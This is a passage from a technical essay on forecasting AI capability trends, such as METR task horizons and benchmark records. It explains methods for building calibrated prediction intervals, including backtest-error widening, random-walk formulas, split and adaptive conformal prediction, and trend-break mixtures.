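| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 183 min | 240 min | 719 min |

Every measurement was above even the fast extrapolation, and the gap grew. By February 2026, the measured horizon was almost four times what the central trend implied.

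Measurement error is unlikely to explain this. The lower bound of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, above the four hours in the fast column. Barry's analysis for METR found that capping all task lengths at eight hours would lower recent horizons by 10–15%. Barry could not rule out that correcting for noise in the task lengths would cut the leading systems' horizons by 60%, but even that would leave Claude Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours.

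These results show that the average rate over the previous six years was a poor guide to the following year. They do not show that the confidence interval of 171 to 249 days had poor coverage, because it was a range for that average. Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of the change, since the 2024–2025 data alone gave a faster trend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, from April 2025, used the faster pace to calculate that if the horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach 16 hours in about another year, beyond what METR's tasks could measure. At that rate the horizon in February 2026 would have been about 10 hours, against the 12 that METR measured, and in May METR added its warning about values above 16 hours. The extrapolation did well, but it had no interval, and a successful guess is easy to find afterwards among many comments.

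The same commenter expected horizons on more realistic tasks to keep doubling only every seven months. METR's main series can't test that half of the prediction, because it consists mostly of well-defined tasks that a program can score.

Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for reaching a one-month horizon. That forecast can't be settled yet, but it looks too late. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is the working week that Faisal reported, about 40 hours, it is two doublings short of a month. Counted from METR's November update, those doublings would be complete around January 2028 even at the original doubling time of 212 days, and in mid-2027 at Faisal's 3.6 months. The interval could still prove right if progress slows considerably or if measurements on longer tasks come out lower.

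### Which intervals anyone can test

Very few published extrapolations come with an interval that a tester can score today.

| Forecast | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues: dates for three thresholds | 95% intervals | Two hits and a probable miss |
| Pimpale and colleagues: scores for January 2026 | Single numbers | Only the errors can be scored |
| AI Futures Project: SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | Single number | Only the error can be scored |
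| Kwa and colleagues: date of a one-month horizon | 80% interval | Open |
| Ho and colleagues: capability in October 2028 | 95% interval for the slope alone | Open |
| Moss: threshold dates for each curve | 95% interval per curve | Open |

*Meta Models* (2026) shows how such a test could work on a related problem. It forecasts a single large language model's prediction error, or loss, on the Paloma benchmark while the model is still in training. The first forecast used 77 checkpoints from four smaller training runs and five early results from the large one, which was then 3.84% complete. The researchers saved the forecast under a version-control timestamp on 25 August 2026, about five hours before the next result. They left it unchanged and scored it only against later results.

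All 14 later results fell inside the 90% intervals. The average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the formula the run's developers had fitted to the smaller runs. If the results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get all 14 inside the intervals about 23% of the time. But they were successive points on one smooth curve, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 independent results. The loss within one training run is also easier to extrapolate than a record score, because it doesn't depend on when a developer releases a model or which scaffold a tester uses. The run crashed about 15% of the way through, so the forecast for its final loss, 2.03 with an interval of 1.85 to 2.46, still can't be checked.

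## Correcting intervals with past errors

Forecasters can set an interval's width from their backtest errors instead of the scatter around the fitted line. Backtest errors are usually larger. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, explains that the scatter comes from the points used to fit the curve, while forecast errors also reflect a wrong choice of curve and later changes in the trend. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* checked this on 1,001 series. About the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals in the data used for fitting, but the share was much higher in forecasts for most methods and lead times.

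### Widening by the spread of past errors

The simplest correction has three steps:

1. Run the backtest and record each error at the lead time of the new forecast, on the scale used for the fit.
2. Calculate the root-mean-square error, a typical size for the misses.
3. Add a multiple of it to the new forecast, and subtract the same amount, to get the ends of the interval.

The committee that sets US interest rates publishes past forecast errors, averaged over the previous 20 years, next to its economic forecasts. According to *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017), a range of one root-mean-square error either side of the forecast covers roughly 70% of outcomes. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval needs 1.645 times that distance, and more if there are few past errors to estimate from.

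The earlier backtest on the invented benchmark required at least five records and produced two one-year errors. Lowering the minimum to three records raises the number of errors to four.

| Origin | Forecast | Record a year later | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year 3 | 43.8% | 37.8% | −0.25 |
| Half-year 4 | 48.5% | 52.5% | +0.16 |
| Half-year 5 | 57.0% | 55.0% | −0.08 |
| Half-year 6 | 69.5% | 66.8% | −0.12 |

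The root-mean-square error is 0.165. With four errors, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 2.132, so the interval for next June is 1.471 ± 0.353 on the logit scale, or 75.4% to 86.1%. The regression formula gave 76.6% to 85.3%. The correction is small because the invented series follows its fitted line closely.

So few errors give only a rough estimate of how wide the interval should be. If the forecaster used only the last two errors and the normal multiplier of 1.645, the interval would shrink to 78.6% to 83.8%. Two good forecasts would then have narrowed an interval that was probably too narrow already. The t multiplier for two errors, 2.920, prevents this and gives 76.3% to 85.5%. It still treats the errors as independent, although the forecast periods overlap, which makes the effective sample size smaller than the number of errors.

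Three of the four errors are negative, so the line was too high in those cases. The forecaster could shift the interval down by the average error, which would lower the central forecast from 81.3% to 80.2%. But with four overlapping errors, that would mostly be fitting noise. A shift makes more sense when the errors have the same sign across several generations of models.

### Borrowing errors from other forecasts

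The US committee also uses other forecasters' errors, because its own long-range record is short and the forecasters differ little in accuracy. Benchmark forecasters can do the same, but the width of the interval depends heavily on whose errors they use. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath had a root-mean-square error of 0.65 logits, about four times that of the invented backtest. Using those four errors widens the interval for next June to 52–95%. The errors come from real forecasts, but all four are from a single year, and the benchmarks may have been harder to predict than one with a steady trend.

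Farmer and Lafond made errors from different technologies comparable by dividing each error by the noise in that technology's yearly changes. On a logarithmic scale, this noise ranged from 0.02 for American milk to 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster also tended to be noisier, so a forecaster who uses raw errors from slow-moving benchmarks will probably make the interval for a fast-moving one too narrow.

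They also needed a rule for how errors grow with lead time. They treated progress as a random walk with drift, in which each period adds an average gain plus a surprise, and the surprise never fades. A regression line assumes instead that the next record will fall near the line wherever the last one was. Their formula gives a half-width of

$$t\,\hat K\sqrt{\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

where $\hat K$ is the standard deviation of the past changes, $m$ is their number and $\tau$ is the lead time in periods. The first term under the root comes from accumulating surprises and the second from uncertainty about the average gain.

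The invented benchmark has seven half-yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.195. The central forecast is still 81.3%, but the half-width is now 0.608 on the logit scale, about twice that of the regression interval, and the interval runs from 70.3% to 88.9%. Farmer and Lafond report that, on average, the random walk predicts technology costs better than a trend line does, especially at short lead times.

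Even this formula underestimated the errors under the assumption that surprises in successive years were unrelated. The predicted mean squared error was about half the actual one, so the intervals would have been roughly 30% too narrow. The correction was to let part of each surprise carry over into the next year, using one carryover value for all technologies, chosen to match the observed errors. The formula then worked well at lead times of up to 20 years. The observed errors include the effects of trend breaks, because some of the technologies had them.

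If the forecaster estimates a separate width for each lead time, chance can make the two-year interval narrower than the one-year interval. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) rules this out by not allowing widths to shrink as the lead time grows.

There is also a case for using residuals from the fit, provided the forecaster rescales them. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, compared rescaled residuals with true forecast errors on 14,407 monthly series, forecasting up to a year ahead. They combined three forecasting models with four ways of turning errors into distributions. Every variant beat the standard normal distribution on average, by up to 4.6% on the continuous ranked probability score. Rescaled residuals did better than true forecast errors in 11 of the 12 combinations.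 Residuals are also more plentiful, which matters for short series. However, the rescaling uses the fitted model to determine how uncertainty grows with lead time, so it won't reveal a break that the model leaves out.

### Split conformal prediction

The multiples used so far assume a normal distribution. Split conformal prediction avoids that assumption by using only the ranks of past errors. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give the procedure. Take $n$ past absolute errors $R_1,\dots,R_n$ from a model that was not fitted to those outcomes, and sort them. The interval with nominal level $1-\alpha$ is

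$$\hat y\pm R_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

where $\hat y$ is the new forecast, $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest error and the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the interval is infinite.

The guarantee holds if the $n$ past errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so the chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

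A finite 90% interval needs at least nine past errors. Nine errors give $k=0.9\times10=9$, so the interval uses the largest error. Eight errors give $0.9\times9=8.1$, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth error. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors, since $0.95\times20=19$, while 18 errors give 18.05, which rounds up to 19. A forecaster who uses signed errors to allow for bias needs at least 19 even for a 90% interval, because each end must leave out 5%.

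With four past errors on the invented benchmark, 80% is the highest level at which the interval is finite. That interval extends 0.25 logits either side of the forecast, from 77.2% to 84.8%. The forecaster gains one error every six months, so a finite 90% interval, which needs five more errors, would take two and a half years. The trend predicts a record of 93% by then. A finite 95% interval needs fifteen more errors, which would take seven and a half years.

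The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of past errors. With nine independent errors, there is a 13% chance that the largest is so small that the interval covers less than 80% of future outcomes.

Errors from trend forecasts violate exchangeability in several ways. Later fits use more data, so their errors tend to be smaller. Errors from overlapping periods resemble their neighbours, so some orderings of the errors are much more likely than others. The rolling backtest also refits the line at every origin, using outcomes that earlier errors depended on, whereas the standard argument in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires the fitting data to be independent of the calibration errors.

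Correcting intervals with past errors works worst when the trend breaks. If the growth rate on the invented benchmark doubled right after the last record, the forecast for next June would be 0.77 logits too low. Even the largest past error, 0.25 logits, would make the interval too narrow to include the result.

Barber and colleagues bound how much coverage can be lost when the distribution of errors drifts. Suppose the errors are independent and each past error's distribution differs from the new one's by a total variation distance of 0.1, so that no event's probability differs by more than ten percentage points. With nine past errors, their bound on the loss is 17 points, so the 90% interval is guaranteed only 73% coverage.

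One suggestion is to give recent errors more weight, for example by multiplying the weight by a constant $\rho$ below 1 for each step into the past. On data about electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal 90% intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it. But weighting requires more past errors, because a 90% interval is finite only if the weights add up to at least 9. With $\rho=0.95$, that takes 13 errors instead of nine. With $\rho=0.9$, the sum never reaches 9, so the interval is infinite no matter how many errors the forecaster has. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) adds that small weights make the actual coverage more variable.

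Simple versions work well when data are plentiful. *pyconformal* (2026) applied split conformal prediction separately at each lead time, updating it at every origin with all the errors known by then. This reached the 90% coverage target on three real series with about 1,390 outcomes per lead time. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), five of eight methods reached 90%. One of the five was the ordinary parametric interval, so conformal methods are not always an improvement.

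### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the interval after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and update it by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly. The step size $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment.

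Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma=0.005$ on daily stock market data. From a working level of 90%, a hit lowers the level to 89.95% and a miss raises it to 90.45%. These adjustments kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis for shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where a fixed rule failed. With one benchmark outcome a year, the same step size would adjust the level far too slowly, since ten misses in ten years would raise it only to 94.5%.

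They prove that, whatever process produces the data, the miss rate $r_T$ over the first $T$ outcomes satisfies

$$|r_T-\alpha|\le\frac1T\left(1+\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the starting value of $\alpha_t$. For 90% intervals with $\gamma=0.005$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. The bound says nothing for the first 181 outcomes, and guaranteeing a miss rate within five points of 10% takes 3,620. That is about 14 years of trading days, or 3,620 years of annual benchmark results. This is a worst case, and the method can do much better if the initial intervals are roughly right.

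A larger step makes the intervals adjust faster but also makes them erratic. With $\gamma=0.1$, one miss raises the working level from 90% to 99%. A second miss pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero, which makes the next eight intervals infinite. Infinite intervals always contain the outcome, so long-run coverage reaches its target even though the forecaster publishes nothing useful for eight years.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses the related criticism that the method only compensates for earlier misses without learning the right interval width. It grouped the intervals from an improved version of the method by their working level. Coverage was close to 90% in nearly every group, whereas compensation alone would have made it too high for the wide intervals and too low for the narrow ones. This is good evidence for long series with frequent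 outcomes, but benchmark forecasters don't have such series.

### Mixing curves and allowing for a break

When past errors are scarce, the forecaster can put the missing uncertainty in by assumption. Chatfield recommends mixing several models instead of relying on the one that fits best. The procedure is a short simulation:

1. List the plausible curves and give each a weight.
2. Draw a curve according to the weights.
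3. Draw a result from that curve's forecast distribution.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 90% of the results.

On the invented benchmark, the straight line gives an interval of 76.6% to 85.3% and the quadratic gives 69.5% to 87.5%. With equal weights, the mixture gives roughly 72% to 86%. The mixture interval assumes that one of the listed curves is about right and that the weights are reasonable, and eight points are too few to check either assumption.

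A mixture can include a trend break in the same way. The earlier one-in-five chance of a break, with growth equally likely to double or halve, cut the regression interval's coverage to about 75%. To restore 90%, the forecaster draws from three distributions:

| Case | Weight | Centre of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 80% | 81.3% |
| Growth halves | 10% | 74.8% |
| Growth doubles | 10% | 90.4% |

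Each component of the mixture keeps the scatter of the original forecast. The middle 90% of the mixture runs from 73.9% to 90.4%, almost twice as wide as before. If the chance of a break is one in ten instead, the interval is about 75% to 88%.

The data give little evidence about which of these chances is right. Suppose a forecaster has seen one break in five years and assumes that breaks arrive at random at a constant rate. The best estimate is an 18% chance of a break in the next year, but a 90% confidence interval for that chance runs from 1% to 61%. The forecaster should therefore publish the assumed chance of a break with the forecast interval, so that readers can substitute their own.

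### What BenchPress shows

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) is the closest thing to a large test of corrected intervals on AI benchmarks, though it covers missing scores rather than future ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the model-by-benchmark table. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores by converting percentages to logits, giving each model and benchmark its own offset, and adding two factors that capture how models' strengths match what the benchmarks test. When they hid known scores and used BenchPress to predict them, the median error was 4.6 points.

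The researchers tested the intervals on the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each, hiding the same ten scores on every one. They then revealed between 5 and 20 of each benchmark's remaining scores and built 80% conformal intervals, setting the width for each benchmark from the errors on the other 22.

| Scores revealed | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width, in points | Median error, in points |
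|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 80.0% | 23.3 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 79.8% | 23.0 | 4.7 |

Coverage stayed almost exactly at its nominal level while the intervals became 29% narrower. Most of the gain came from the first ten scores.

Coverage near 80% in this test doesn't establish coverage for future models. The hidden scores and the errors that set the interval widths come from the same table, covering the same models and period. That makes them close to exchangeable by design, so the conformal method should produce coverage near 80%. A forecaster predicting next year's record has no scores for the model that will set it, and that model may be stronger than any in the table.

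Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test on 27 newly released models, using only older models to fit the method. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores revealed, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. They counted each revealed score as an error of zero, which exaggerates the improvement from revealing more scores, especially for models with only 20 to 30 known scores. They did not report interval coverage for this test.

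Another of their experiments suggests that the errors would not be exchangeable over time. They predicted the newest third of the models from either the oldest or the middle third, and the oldest third gave worse predictions. Interval widths calibrated on one generation could therefore be too narrow for a much later one. The table includes release dates, so someone could test this directly by fitting BenchPress at successive past dates, issuing 80% intervals for each new model and counting how many contain the actual score.

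### Whether the corrected intervals are too wide to use

The corrections give very different intervals for the same forecast of 81.3%.

| How the forecaster sets the width | 90% interval for next June |
|---|---|
| Regression formula | 76.6% to 85.3% |
| Four backtest errors | 75.4% to 86.1% |
| Line and quadratic, equal weights | 72% to 86% |
| One-in-five chance of a trend break | 74% to 90% |
| Random walk | 70% to 89% |
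| Errors of AI Digest's survey medians | 52% to 95% |

A narrow interval with a false confidence level doesn't reduce the uncertainty, even though a range of 52% to 95% is hard to plan around and a decision-maker might reasonably prefer a narrower one that is sometimes wrong. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook* acknowledges that uncertainty about the US economy is quite large but argues for publishing estimates of it, partly so that the public sees large errors as normal and policymakers prepare for a range of conditions.

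Forecasters can also use the interval score, where lower is better, to decide whether to widen an interval to allow for a break. If the chance of a break is one in five, the regression interval has an expected score of 1.99 on the logit scale, and the interval that allows for a break has 1.47. If a break is impossible, the expected scores are 0.80 and 1.24, so the regression interval is better. The two scores are equal when the chance of a break is about 9%, so a forecaster who thinks breaks are less likely than that has good reason to use the narrower interval.

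Intervals can be wider than they need to be for a given coverage. In *pyconformal*'s tests, split conformal prediction and one rival method both reached 90% coverage, but the rival's intervals were 1.6 to 3 times as wide.

Readers who need a narrower range can use a lower nominal level. With the one-in-five chance of a break, the 50% interval for next June is about 79% to 83%, hardly wider than the regression formula's 80% to 83%, because the possible break mostly affects the tails. A forecaster who publishes both the 50% interval and the wider one gives planners a central range and shows them how far outside it the result could fall.

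Corrected intervals need a new test on outcomes that were not used to set their width. If a forecaster widens the intervals until 90% of them contain the result in a backtest, that coverage is no evidence that future intervals will do as well.
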